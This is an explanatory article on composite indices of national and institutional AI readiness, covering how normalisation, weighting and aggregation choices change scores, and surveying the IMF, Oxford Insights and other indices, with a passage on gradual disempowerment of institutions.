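# Composite indices of institutional readiness for advanced AI

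## What readiness indices measure

A composite index of AI readiness is a single score for how well placed a country or organisation is to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Its makers collect many facts, such as how many households have broadband and whether parliament has passed an AI law, and combine them by a fixed formula into a number, often between 0 and 1 or 0 and 100. One of the oldest is the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. Its eighth edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries.

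Depending on the index, "readiness" can mean the capacity to use AI and profit from it, to cope with disruption to jobs and industries, or to prevent serious harm from very capable systems. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another, so an index's title is a poor guide to what its score means.

### From facts to a score

A toy index for an invented country, Varnia, has four measurements, called indicators. Two describe infrastructure and two describe government institutions. Each pair forms a pillar with its own sub-score.

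| Pillar | Indicator | Varnia's figure | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Households with broadband | 80% | 80 |
| Infrastructure | Public services available online | 60% | 60 |
| Institutions | National AI strategy exists | Yes | 100 |
| Institutions | Civil servants trained to use AI | 20% | 20 |

The last column converts different kinds of data to one scale, on which a "yes" becomes 100 points. Averaging within the pillars gives Varnia 70 for infrastructure and 60 for institutions. A pillar's weight is how much it counts toward the total. If the two pillars are weighted equally, Varnia scores 65. If the index's designers decide that infrastructure matters more and give it 70% of the weight, Varnia scores 67 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 60), although nothing in the country has changed.

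The score runs from 0 to 100. A country that scores 100 has earned every available point but may still have a great deal left to do. The total also doesn't show how a country scored on each component. Four out of five Varnian civil servants have no AI training, but Varnia recovers many of the points it loses for this by having a strategy document.

Real indices have the same structure but more parts. Iida and colleagues use 69 indicators in six pillars. Weights can be explicitly a matter of judgement. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores countries on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient, gives 20% of the total to the policy environment and 15% each to institutional engagement and research. Indicators are sometimes small indices themselves. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the indicator for access to public information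 combines two measures from the World Justice Project, one on how well a state publicises its laws and data and one on the right to information.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* argues that a single measure lets policymakers compare complicated things, identify the dimension that lags and explain the matter to the public. It also cites a warning from the standard handbook on composite indicators, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a badly built index can send misleading policy messages and obscure failures. The first of the handbook's ten recommended steps, taken before any work with data, is to develop a theoretical framework that defines what the index is supposed to measure.

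### Three kinds of readiness

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) distinguishes adoption readiness, the capacity to use AI and benefit from it, from the capacity to adapt to what AI does to an economy. Adopting AI takes a workforce with science graduates and AI researchers, and institutions with a strategy and a data law. Adapting to it takes retraining, help for people who lose their jobs, and regulators who can change course and enforce rules. A country with excellent networks and tech-savvy officials may have rigid labour markets and a weak safety net, while some countries with little AI have good retraining programmes and flexible institutions.

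A third concept is safety preparedness, the capacity to foresee, prevent and respond to serious harm from advanced AI. Measuring it requires different facts, such as whether any public body has the staff and the legal right to test a powerful model before its release, whether companies have to report serious incidents, and who can order a system switched off and how quickly that would happen.

Suppose Varnia has now done everything an adoption index rewards. Every household has fast broadband, the universities train engineers, and the tax office and hospitals run on AI systems from foreign suppliers. Varnia scores 90 for adoption. It pays decent unemployment benefits but retrains hardly anyone, so it scores 50 for adaptation. It scores 10 for safety preparedness because no Varnian agency can inspect the systems, nobody has to report a failure, and the hospitals have let go of the staff who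 knew how to work without the software. High adoption makes this lack of preparedness more dangerous, since a country that runs its hospitals on AI has more to lose when the AI fails than a country that never bought it.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes an AI Preparedness Index, which Levy Yeyati treats as a measure of adaptation, with a focus on social protection and flexible labour markets. The full list of indicators, given in Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, only partly supports this reading. It includes fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post, science graduates, research spending and tariffs. A few indicators, such as retraining policies and the share of people with social protection, would matter to someone who has lost a job to AI. None is about the safety of AI systems, so a country could rank first without employing anyone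 who knows how to test a model.

Puerta Pereira sorts nine AI indices by what they cover. Four, including the IMF's, cover development and adoption, two cover governance and responsibility, and three cover both. Governance here mostly means law, ethics, human rights and democratic values. This overlaps with safety preparedness, because a regulator with the power to enforce a privacy law has some of what it needs to enforce a safety rule. But a government can sign declarations on responsible AI and still have nobody who could handle an emergency. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI shows that more countries are adopting AI strategies and laws, but many still lack the means to enforce them.

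Of the six pillars in the Oxford Insights index, Resilience comes closest to measuring safety preparedness. Iida and colleagues define it as how far a government manages the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI, including monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security. iAfrica's *Egypt Tops Africa in Oxford Insights’ 2025 Government AI Readiness Index* reports that Egypt scored 62.81 on Resilience. Because that score combines safety with the other challenges, it does not show whether Egypt is better at protecting jobs or at preparing for an attack.

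### Two senses of institutional alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Writers also apply the word to institutions, in two quite different senses.

In the first sense, an institution is aligned when it fits a system that it has to use. A hospital lacks this fit if it buys software that detects sepsis early but has no nurse free to answer the alarm. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026), whose Institutional Alignment Readiness framework deals with this kind of fit, points out that a ministry or school system can be "AI ready" in a broad sense and still lack the trained operators or legal groundwork that a particular model needs. A national score gives little information about such gaps.

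The second sense is about whether institutions keep serving people as AI takes over more of their work. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues raised the worry that they might not, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers and clerks, and firms need workers. If AI systems do these jobs better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people one post at a time, and people lose the influence that came with being needed, even if no AI system seizes power.

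*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with colleagues who use AI assistants. If these human-AI teams win because they are faster, but their output drifts from what people working alone would have valued, important work moves away from human values even though people are still doing it. The study measures individual users, not institutions.

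*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two scenarios, one of them from Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions slowly and more or less irreversibly stop serving human interests. It finds that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human influence shrinks. Anyone who expects progress to stall, or expects people to push back long before institutions reach that point, has a reason to doubt the conclusion.

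*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry that does not depend on anyone losing a job. It argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with everyone else's. On a social media platform, for example, a user wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software measures this as engagement, the company measures engagement as daily active users, and the market measures those users as quarterly revenue, which reflects very little of what the user wanted. A similar thing happens in schools when political debate settles on test scores rather than the well-rounded citizens that people wanted. The paper proposes "full-stack alignment", which means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, using richer descriptions of what people value.

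Adoption readiness can conflict with alignment in this second sense. A ministry that hands its casework to AI counts as a success on an adoption index, but on the gradual disempowerment account it has also become slightly less dependent on people.

Nobody appears to have built a composite index of institutional alignment in the second sense. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) states that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how AI erodes human decision-making, and proposes three. All three concern decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter: how these coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

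For example, if five officials decide benefit appeals by majority vote, any three of them can settle a case, which makes ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems replace two of the officials, only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human. If a third official is replaced, no all-human coalition is left, and the three AI systems can decide every appeal between them. The minimal coalition size stays at three throughout, even though the makeup of the coalitions changes. Moon and Boudreaux also describe a pathway that a count of seats would miss, in which AI systems shape which options reach the human decision-makers.

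*The AI Power Disparity Index* comes closest to a full index, but it is still a concept. It would measure how much power groups such as technology companies hold over others in the AI ecosystem, which is relevant to whether institutions serve people but not a direct measure of it. The paper focuses on the first of the handbook's ten steps and leaves the choice of indicators to later rounds of expert consultation. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, collects separate indicators related to gradual disempowerment but gives no overall score.

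### A short history

The first AI indices measured AI itself rather than readiness for it. Shoham (2017), in *Towards the AI Index*, argued that public debate about AI needed a factual basis, starting with which areas were progressing and how fast. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) tracked conference attendance, venture capital and how well computers could recognise images or prove theorems. It also included an exploratory composite measure of the field's liveliness, the AI Vibrancy Index. In the same year Oxford Insights produced what Miller and Stirling (2019), in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, call the world's first index of government AI readiness. It assessed how well placed national governments were to take advantage of AI in their operations and public services. It ranked 35 OECD countries, according to Holyrood's *UK knocked off top spot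 in international AI ranking*, and IoT Tech News (2017) reported that the United Kingdom came first.

Miller and Stirling widened the ranking to 194 governments and put Singapore at the top. China came only 20th, largely because data were missing. Other publishers followed, including the IMF and the news company Tortoise Media. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) issued an index of national AI capabilities, and ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) drew on a survey of 3,335 public servants. In September the industry body WITSA (2026) scored 105 economies on 83 indicators. Earlier editions of the Oxford Insights index assessed how ready a government was to implement AI in public services. In the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues instead assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, reasoning that governments also promote AI elsewhere in the economy and have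 to limit its harms.

### Who uses the scores

Miller and Stirling wrote that they wanted to show policymakers where they were doing well and where to direct attention next, not to fuel a global race. Similarly, the OECD says its index should help governments track how far they have carried out the organisation's recommendation on AI. Iida and colleagues list national governments, UNESCO and the G20 among the users of their index.

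Levy Yeyati makes the stronger claim that governments and international organisations use these scores to allocate budgets, design AI strategies and shape reputations. A later version of his paper, *Are We Ready for AI?* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026), also describes the indices as influential in national strategies and development priorities. This is plausible but hard to confirm. He says, for example, that the United Arab Emirates hired away top talent to climb the innovation rankings, but governments have many other reasons to want talented people.

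Governments' use of the rankings for publicity is much easier to document. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness* reports that Kazakhstan's AI ministry highlighted the country's rise from 76th to 60th in the Oxford Insights ranking. Egypt rose from 65th to 51st, and iAfrica quotes its communications minister, Amr Talaat, saying the result reflects progress in applying AI to public services. However, Egypt's perfect score of 100 was for Policy Capacity, which covers designing and resourcing policy, and its overall score was 57.5. Both countries rose between the 2024 and 2025 editions, when the index's question and indicators changed, so some of the movement may come from those changes rather than from developments in either country.

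## How scale, normalisation and aggregation shape a score

A readiness score depends both on facts about a country and on how the makers of the index process them. The 2008 handbook by the OECD and European Commission sets out ten steps for building an index. The makers first define what they want to measure, then choose data, fill the gaps and check how the indicators move together. Next, they put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), and weight and combine them (aggregation). In the last four steps, they recalculate the score under other assumptions, trace it back to the data, compare it with other measures and decide how to present it.

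Suppose an index of safety preparedness has only two indicators: how many AI safety staff a government employs per million people, and what share of its agencies have a plan for AI incidents. Country A has 10 staff per million and plans in 20% of its agencies, B has 6 and 45%, and C has 2 and 70%. Depending on the formula, any of the three can come first, or they can all tie.

### Choosing data and filling gaps

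The handbook advises against mixing a system's inputs with its outputs. An index of innovation performance, for instance, should count new products but not research spending. By that standard, the example index of staff and plans is weak, because both indicators are inputs. The staff may be unable to find a dangerous flaw, and the plans may never have been used.

The handbook also recommends adjusting for a country's size, which is why staff are counted per million people. This is debatable for safety work, because testing an AI model thoroughly probably takes about as many people in a small country as in a large one. Ten staff per million means 10 people in a country of one million, while two per million means 200 people in a country of 100 million.

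Figures are often missing. Suppose B hasn't published its staff numbers, that 20 staff per million would earn the full score of 1, and that the total is the average of the two indicators. B would score 0.375 with the real figure. Leaving out the staff indicator gives B 0.45, its score for plans alone, and treating the gap as a zero gives it 0.225. Another option is to borrow a value from a similar country, which is one form of imputation. B then scores 0.475 with A's staff figure and 0.275 with C's.

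Leaving the indicator out amounts to filling the gap with the average of the country's other indicators, as the methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* points out. For B, this means assuming 9 staff per million, 50% more than it has. The index normally fills gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), which compares AI activity in 36 countries, uses the median of all countries instead.

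Both methods assume that countries with missing data resemble the countries that have data. This could easily be wrong for safety, since a government with hardly any safety staff has little reason to disclose this. According to the handbook, no statistical test can show whether figures are missing for such a reason. It quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called imputation "both seductive and dangerous" because it leads people to believe the data are complete. One partial remedy is to fill each gap several times with different plausible values and see how much the score changes.

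The fourth step is to check for overlap between indicators. If two of them measure nearly the same thing, it counts twice. In an index of e-business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The correlation alone can't determine whether to keep both, because that depends on a judgement about what they mean.

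Some index makers go further and take their weights from these correlations, using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to indicators that vary a lot and move together. This works badly for safety, because a safeguard that no country has doesn't vary and would get no weight, however badly everyone needs it. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) tried the technique on ten invented countries with five measures of wellbeing. The country ranked first had scored zero on both environmental measures.

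### Putting indicators on one scale

The fifth step converts every indicator to a common scale, because staff numbers and percentages cannot be added together. In these formulas, *x* is the country's figure.

| Method | Formula | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (*x* − lowest in sample) ÷ (highest in sample − lowest in sample) | 0 to 1 |
| Goalposts | (*x* − lower limit) ÷ (upper limit − lower limit), with both limits set in advance | 0 to 1, if figures beyond a limit count as the limit |
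| Z-score | (*x* − sample mean) ÷ sample standard deviation | Centred on 0, with no fixed ends |
| Rank | Position of the country when sorted by *x* | 1 to the number of countries |

The standard deviation measures how spread out the countries' values are. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes min-max scaling as the most common of these normalisation methods.

With min-max scaling, A gets 1 for staff and 0 for plans, C gets the reverse, and B gets 0.5 for each. With equal weights, all three score 0.5. A fourth country, D, then joins the index with 42 staff per million and plans in 20% of its agencies.

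| Country | Staff per million | Agencies with a plan | Min-max without D | Min-max with D | Goalposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| B | 6 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| C | 2 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 42 | 20% | – | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A has lost four-fifths of its score, although nothing in A has changed. Before D joined, the staff figures ran from 2 to 10, so each extra person per million was worth an eighth of the scale. Now they run from 2 to 42, and each extra person is worth a fortieth. A's advantage in staff therefore counts for much less, while C's advantage in plans counts for as much as before. The handbook warns that extreme values can become "unintended benchmarks" for the rest. Some index makers trim these values before rescaling. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for instance, lowered any value above the 97.5th percentile to that level.

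Goalposts avoid the problem. The last column uses limits of 0 and 20 for staff and 0% and 100% for plans, and counts D's 42 staff as 20. A, B and C get the same scores whether or not D is included. But somebody has to choose the limits, and that choice can change the ranking. If the upper limit for staff were 10 instead of 20, A would score 0.6, B 0.525 and C 0.45, which would reverse their order.

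Z-scores and ranks are as sensitive to newcomers as min-max scaling. A, B and C tie on z-scores and average rank until D joins, and then A falls behind B and C on both. With ranks, removing a country can even reverse the order of those that remain. In an example that the handbook takes from Fishburn, four countries earn points for their rank on each of seven indicators. When the last-place country leaves, the countries in first and third place swap positions.

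Some methods can also hide change over time. If all four governments hired five more people per million, their min-max scores, z-scores and ranks would stay the same, because these methods reflect only differences between countries. Only the goalpost scores could rise. An index can avoid this by keeping the first year's lowest and highest values as permanent limits, but a country that later exceeds the first-year maximum will score more than 1. It can also take the limits from all years combined, but then its makers must recalculate the old scores whenever a country sets a new high or low.

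All of these formulas except ranking count each additional staff member equally. But going from 2 to 4 safety staff per million people probably makes more difference than going from 40 to 42. Taking logarithms first allows for this, because each doubling then adds the same amount to the score. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index used logarithms for telephones and electricity, which matter most in the early stages of development.

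### What the top of the scale means

The meaning of a top score depends on how the makers built the scale, and a country that gets one may still have work to do.

Min-max scaling puts the best performer in the sample at the top of the scale and the worst at the bottom. InCiSE's *Sensitivity analysis*, for a 2019 index of how effective national civil services are, gives the United Kingdom 1.000 and Hungary 0.000. Hungary's zero means only that it came last of the 38 countries in the index, and its score would rise if a weaker country joined. The United Kingdom's 1.000 doesn't rule out serious faults that all 38 countries share.

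When experts score governments against a rubric (a list of written criteria), the top score means that a government met every criterion. If the rubric awards points for publishing an incident plan but not for rehearsing it, a government that has never rehearsed its plan can still get full marks.

A score of 100 can mean different things within a single index. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, 100 on a policy indicator means that a country earned all 22 points in the rubric. For figures from outside sources, such as the World Bank, 100 means the best result among the countries covered. The total averages both kinds of score, so it can't be read simply as a share of rubric points or as a comparison with the best country.

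The third possibility is that the top of the scale means "enough for the task". This meaning matters most for safety, but it is the hardest to justify because it requires evidence from outside the index about how many AI systems need testing each year, how long a test takes, and how fast an agency has to react when something goes wrong. The upper limit of 20 staff per million in the example is a convenient number with no such evidence behind it.

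Even a well-founded limit can go out of date. Suppose a country's inspectors can examine 40 AI systems a year and 50 need examining. A few years later, they can examine 50, but 100 need examining. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100 systems, the country's score has risen from 40 to 50, but the share of systems it can examine, out of those that need it, has fallen from 80% to 50%, and the number left unexamined has grown from 10 to 50.

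Scaling against other countries would not reveal this either. If every country's capacity grew by a quarter while the need doubled, all the min-max scores would stay the same and the leader would still score 1.

The obvious remedy is to score the share of the need that a country meets. Nobody knows the need exactly, but a rough estimate may be good enough. If the later need is between 80 and 160 systems, the country meets between 31% and 63% of it, which is below 80% in either case. However, a government that hired more inspectors would still see its score fall if the need grew faster than its capacity, and it might reasonably complain that the score does not reflect its efforts. It seems better to publish capacity and the share of need separately, so that a government can see both what it has achieved and whether that is enough.

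### Weights as rates of exchange

The sixth step begins with weights. Most people treat a weight as a measure of importance, and index makers encourage this. Fattorini and colleagues, for example, rate the importance of each indicator and pillar from 0 to 10.

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* gives 60% of its weight to government policy on AI, 30% to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% to the work of civil society. A country can therefore offset a six-point loss on civil society with a one-point gain on policy. Someone might believe that policy matters more than civil society and still find that trade-off absurd.

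The trade-off between indicators also depends on the normalisation. In the example, staff and plans had equal weights throughout. With min-max scaling and three countries, one extra person per million raised the score as much as plans in another 6.25% of agencies. After D joined, the equivalent was 1.25% of agencies, and with goalposts it was 5%. So asking experts how important staff are compared with plans doesn't produce the number that the formula needs. They would have to say how many agencies' plans they would give up for one more inspector.

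Weights may also reflect the quality of the data. The experts whom Fattorini and colleagues consulted considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries better than others. This precaution is sensible, but it means a low weight in the published index may indicate poor data on an important subject.

An indicator's weight can also differ from its influence on the results. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores are unrelated and publications have a variance of 7, against 1 for each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. Suppose the dean then keeps the weights at a third each but rescales the scores so that all three vary equally, and people who do well at teaching tend to do well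 at administration too, with a correlation of 0.7. Teaching and administration now each have nearly three times as much influence as publications.

Whoever chooses the weights can often choose which country ranks first. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) notes that a country that leads on any one dimension comes first if that dimension gets all the weight. In the goalposts example, a much smaller shift is enough. C leads when staff and plans have equal weights, but if staff get 60%, A scores 0.38, B 0.36 and C 0.34. No weights can put B first in a weighted average.

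Index makers who want weights to express importance can instead compare countries in pairs. In each pair, a country gets the full weight of every indicator on which it does better, and the country with more weight wins. The handbook describes this method and its drawbacks. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so D gets the same weight for having 42 staff to A's 10 as it would for having 11. The results can also be circular, with one country beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. The number of possible rankings to compare grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 with ten countries.

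### Three ways to combine the pillars

Most indices simply average. For scores x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the three main formulas are:

- Arithmetic mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- Geometric mean: x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … (for two equally weighted scores, the square root of x₁ × x₂)
- Minimum: the lowest of x₁, x₂ and so on

As da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain, the arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + …)^(1/p). The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls further, the lowest score counts for more, and in the limit the result is the minimum. The choice of formula therefore determines how far a high score can make up for a low one, which is called the index's compensability.

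Here are the goalpost scores from the example again, this time with all three formulas.

| Country | Staff | Plans | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

Of the original three, C ranks first on the arithmetic mean and last on the geometric mean. B ranks first on the geometric mean because it has no serious weakness, even though it has no outstanding strength. If the index uses only the minimum score, B ranks above D as well.

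The aggregation formula also affects which improvements raise a score most. The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising one of its low scores by one point increases its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point increase on any indicator raises the second country's by 4%. Geometric aggregation therefore gives a government that wants to climb the ranking a stronger reason to work on its weakest areas.

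A geometric mean is zero if any of its components is zero. Min-max scaling always gives the lowest scorer on each indicator a zero, so the two methods work poorly together. With A, B and C alone, A would score 0 overall despite having the most staff, because it has the fewest plans.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces each zero with a billionth. This makes the calculation possible but leaves an organisation with a zero at the bottom. In its robustness tests, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* adds 50 points to every pillar before taking the geometric mean and subtracts 50 afterwards. With two equally weighted pillars, a country with 100 on one and 0 on the other would then get 37 points, compared with 0 from the plain geometric mean and 50 from the arithmetic mean. Adding 50 therefore strongly affects how much a strength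 can offset a weakness.

### When one safeguard is missing

Suppose that stopping a dangerous AI system requires noticing the danger, having the legal power to intervene, and being able to shut the system down. A country has a 90% chance of managing each of the first two and a 10% chance of managing the third. The average is 63%, but if the chances are independent, the country has only about an 8% chance of stopping the system (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

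This is the main argument against letting strong pillars offset weak ones. da Silva Vieira and colleagues give a parallel from farming, known as Liebig's law: the scarcest nutrient limits how much a crop grows, and more of the others won't help. When safeguards form a chain like this, the geometric mean has a real justification, because with equal weights it ranks countries in the same order as their chance of getting through the whole chain. (This holds only if the scores behave like probabilities. A score of 0.9 for staffing is not a 90% chance of anything.)

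Safeguards don't always all have to work, though. If any one of the three could stop the harm by itself, the same country would succeed 99% of the time. The strong safeguards would then make up for the weak one even more than the arithmetic mean allows. A country with few inspectors of its own might be able to rely on tests by another government, or on a law that makes companies report their own. The right formula therefore depends on whether every pillar is necessary or whether they can back each other up, which can't be determined from the statistics without knowing how the institutions work. Backups also give less protection when they are likely to fail together, for instance because they all depend on the same small group of experts.

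Practical considerations also favour compensation. The minimum depends on a single number, so if that number is wrong, the whole score is wrong. The more pillars there are, the more likely it is that the lowest score is low partly by mistake. The minimum also hides many real differences. A and D both get 0.2, for example, although D has four times as many staff. And the lowest pillar determines the score even if it covers something useful but hardly critical, such as a public awareness campaign.

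In an index of adoption readiness, it seems harmless to let high scores partly offset low ones, since a country with mediocre broadband and excellent engineers will probably manage. The case against such compensation is much stronger for safety preparedness, at least for a few functions that nothing else can replace. Switching to the geometric mean may not limit compensation enough. If an index has six equally weighted pillars and a country scores 0.1 on one and a perfect 1 on the other five, its geometric mean is still 0.68.

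A veto deals with this more directly. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend one for dimensions that are necessary, and would use simple averages only at the lower levels of an index, where the indicators are more alike. In their test with invented countries, one method excluded any country that scored below 0.2 on an environmental measure, which removed the country with two zeros. The arithmetic mean had ranked that country eighth of ten and the minimum had ranked it ninth, so among these methods only the veto changed its position much. A veto needs a defensible threshold. In the four-country example, D's score of 0.2 for incident plans would pass a threshold of 0.2 but fail one of 0.21.

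The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* uses a milder device, a penalty for governments that have deployed AI systems posing unacceptable risks to rights or democratic processes. One documented deployment reduces the total score by 4%, and four or more reduce it by 10%. The penalty is meant to stop good results elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse, but they can still offset most of it. A country with 80 points and four such systems ends up with 72, ahead of a country with 70 points and no such systems.

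An index can also leave the degree of compensation open. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) proposes giving each country an interval of scores that covers different degrees of compensation. If the interval in the example runs from the minimum to the arithmetic mean, B gets 0.3 to 0.375 and D gets 0.2 to 0.6. The degree of compensation barely changes B's score. Whether D is well prepared depends almost entirely on whether its large safety staff could cope with an incident in the 80% of agencies that have no plan.

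## Indices built from statistics and policy records

Most AI readiness scores come from desk research. Their makers gather statistics that other bodies publish, add records of what governments have enacted or announced, and combine them with formulas like those above. This is cheap enough to cover nearly every country. But few of the figures that most countries publish are about AI, and hardly any are about safety.

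The four best-known indices of this kind measure different things, and those that focus more narrowly on AI tend to cover fewer countries.

| Index | What it asks | Coverage | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | How favourable are conditions for adopting AI? | 174 economies | 29 or 30 |
| Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | How far can a government harness AI to benefit the public? | 195 countries | 69 |
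| OECD.AI Index | How far has a country carried out the OECD's policy recommendations on AI? | OECD members | 28 |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool | How active is a country in AI? | 36 countries | 42 |

### General statistics in place of AI data

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores each economy between 0 and 1 as of 2023. Eight organisations supply the data, including the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Universal Postal Union. IMF staff min-max scale every indicator to a common range, average the indicators within each of four dimensions (the IMF's word for pillars), and then average the dimensions.

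Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, however many indicators it has, so an indicator carries more weight when its dimension has fewer of them.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each indicator in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 or 3 | 12.5% or 8.3% |

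Each category makes up a quarter of the IMF's index, split equally among its indicators. A country's fixed telephone lines count slightly more than its people's digital skills, because telephones are one of ten indicators in their category and digital skills are one of eleven. The difference is much larger for regulation and ethics, which has only two entries. One is a survey measure of how well a country's laws adapt to digital business models. The other combines government effectiveness with "voice and accountability", which is roughly how free citizens are to speak out and choose their government. This second entry may count as one indicator or two, so the survey measure has either 5.5 or 3.7 times the weight of digital skills. That ratio results from the number of indicators in each category, and the IMF doesn't argue that adaptable laws matter that much more than skills.

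None of these measures is about AI law, so a high score for "regulation and ethics" is not evidence that a country regulates AI. A country that banned untested AI models would gain no points, and it could lose some if the survey's respondents thought the ban made life harder for digital businesses. There is still a reasonable case for using general measures. A competent government with no AI statute may well handle an AI accident better than a weak government with an excellent one, and data on government effectiveness exist for nearly every country.

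Survey perceptions also enter the other dimensions. The IMF classes five of the eleven indicators for human capital and labour markets as perceptions, along with two for infrastructure, one for innovation and all of those for regulation. Together they account for about 46% of the total score. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries because of this reliance on subjective assessments, and recommends treating the scores as a rough guide to where a country could improve. It also warns that nobody yet knows for certain what institutions an economy needs to use AI widely, which makes preparedness hard to measure.

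For some indicators, it isn't clear whether a higher value is better. The index scores flexible wages as an advantage because firms can then pay more to attract the people they need. According to the method note, however, centralised bargaining also has benefits, such as helping workers retrain in their current jobs. A country with strong unions might therefore lose points for an arrangement that helps its workers adapt.

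Other indicators respond slowly. Public spending on education and the two measures of science and engineering graduates are ten-year averages, so doubling the number of graduates in one year would raise the average by only a tenth. Long averages make sense for a workforce, which takes decades to build, but they make the index a poor way to track a government's reaction to AI, which has changed a great deal since 2023.

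IMF staff checked their weighting by recalculating the index with principal component analysis, and they report equivalent results. This somewhat supports the weights within each dimension. However, the recalculation still weighted the four dimensions equally, so it didn't test whether a handful of governance measures should make up a quarter of the score.

In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because each had data for fewer than 25% of the indicators in at least one dimension. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips, lost its score for lack of data on digital infrastructure, probably because six of the ten indicators in that dimension come from the United Nations, of which Taiwan is not a member. The threshold is lenient, since three indicators out of ten are enough for an infrastructure score and one survey measure is enough for a regulation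 score.

### Oxford Insights and the meaning of 100

Oxford Insights also uses general economic data, but it looks for evidence about AI itself as well. Iida and colleagues group 69 indicators into 14 dimensions, which here are subdivisions of the six pillars. The pillars follow a theory of how governments get results. In this theory, a government with the capacity to make AI policy sets rules and secures computing power and data. It can then support the use of AI in public services and the wider economy while managing the disruption and new risks. Iida and colleagues accept that governments can take different routes, such as regulating through law or softer guidance, and they try to give credit for both.

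The United States came first in the 2025 edition with 88.36, followed by France with 80.81 and the United Kingdom with 77.75. The Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore, China, Australia and Norway fill the rest of the top ten. These are the corrected results from January 2026, which replaced a December 2025 version that contained errors. The correction moved Egypt from 51st to 52nd. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

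*Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) includes a methodology annex. The 2025 report does not, but its pillar weights can be inferred from its figures. The text gives total scores for 16 countries, and 14 of these match the table of pillar scores if AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion (the maturity of the AI industry, its workforce and the spread of the technology) get 25% each, Governance and Public Sector Adoption 15% each, and Policy Capacity and Resilience 10% each. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, perhaps because nobody updated the text when the table changed. The 2024 edition took a plain average of three pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*.

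Four countries have a perfect score for Policy Capacity, and they have little else in common.

| Pillar (inferred weight) | United Kingdom | Australia | Serbia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity (10%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI Infrastructure (25%) | 72.5 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| Governance (15%) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| Public Sector Adoption (15%) | 68.9 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
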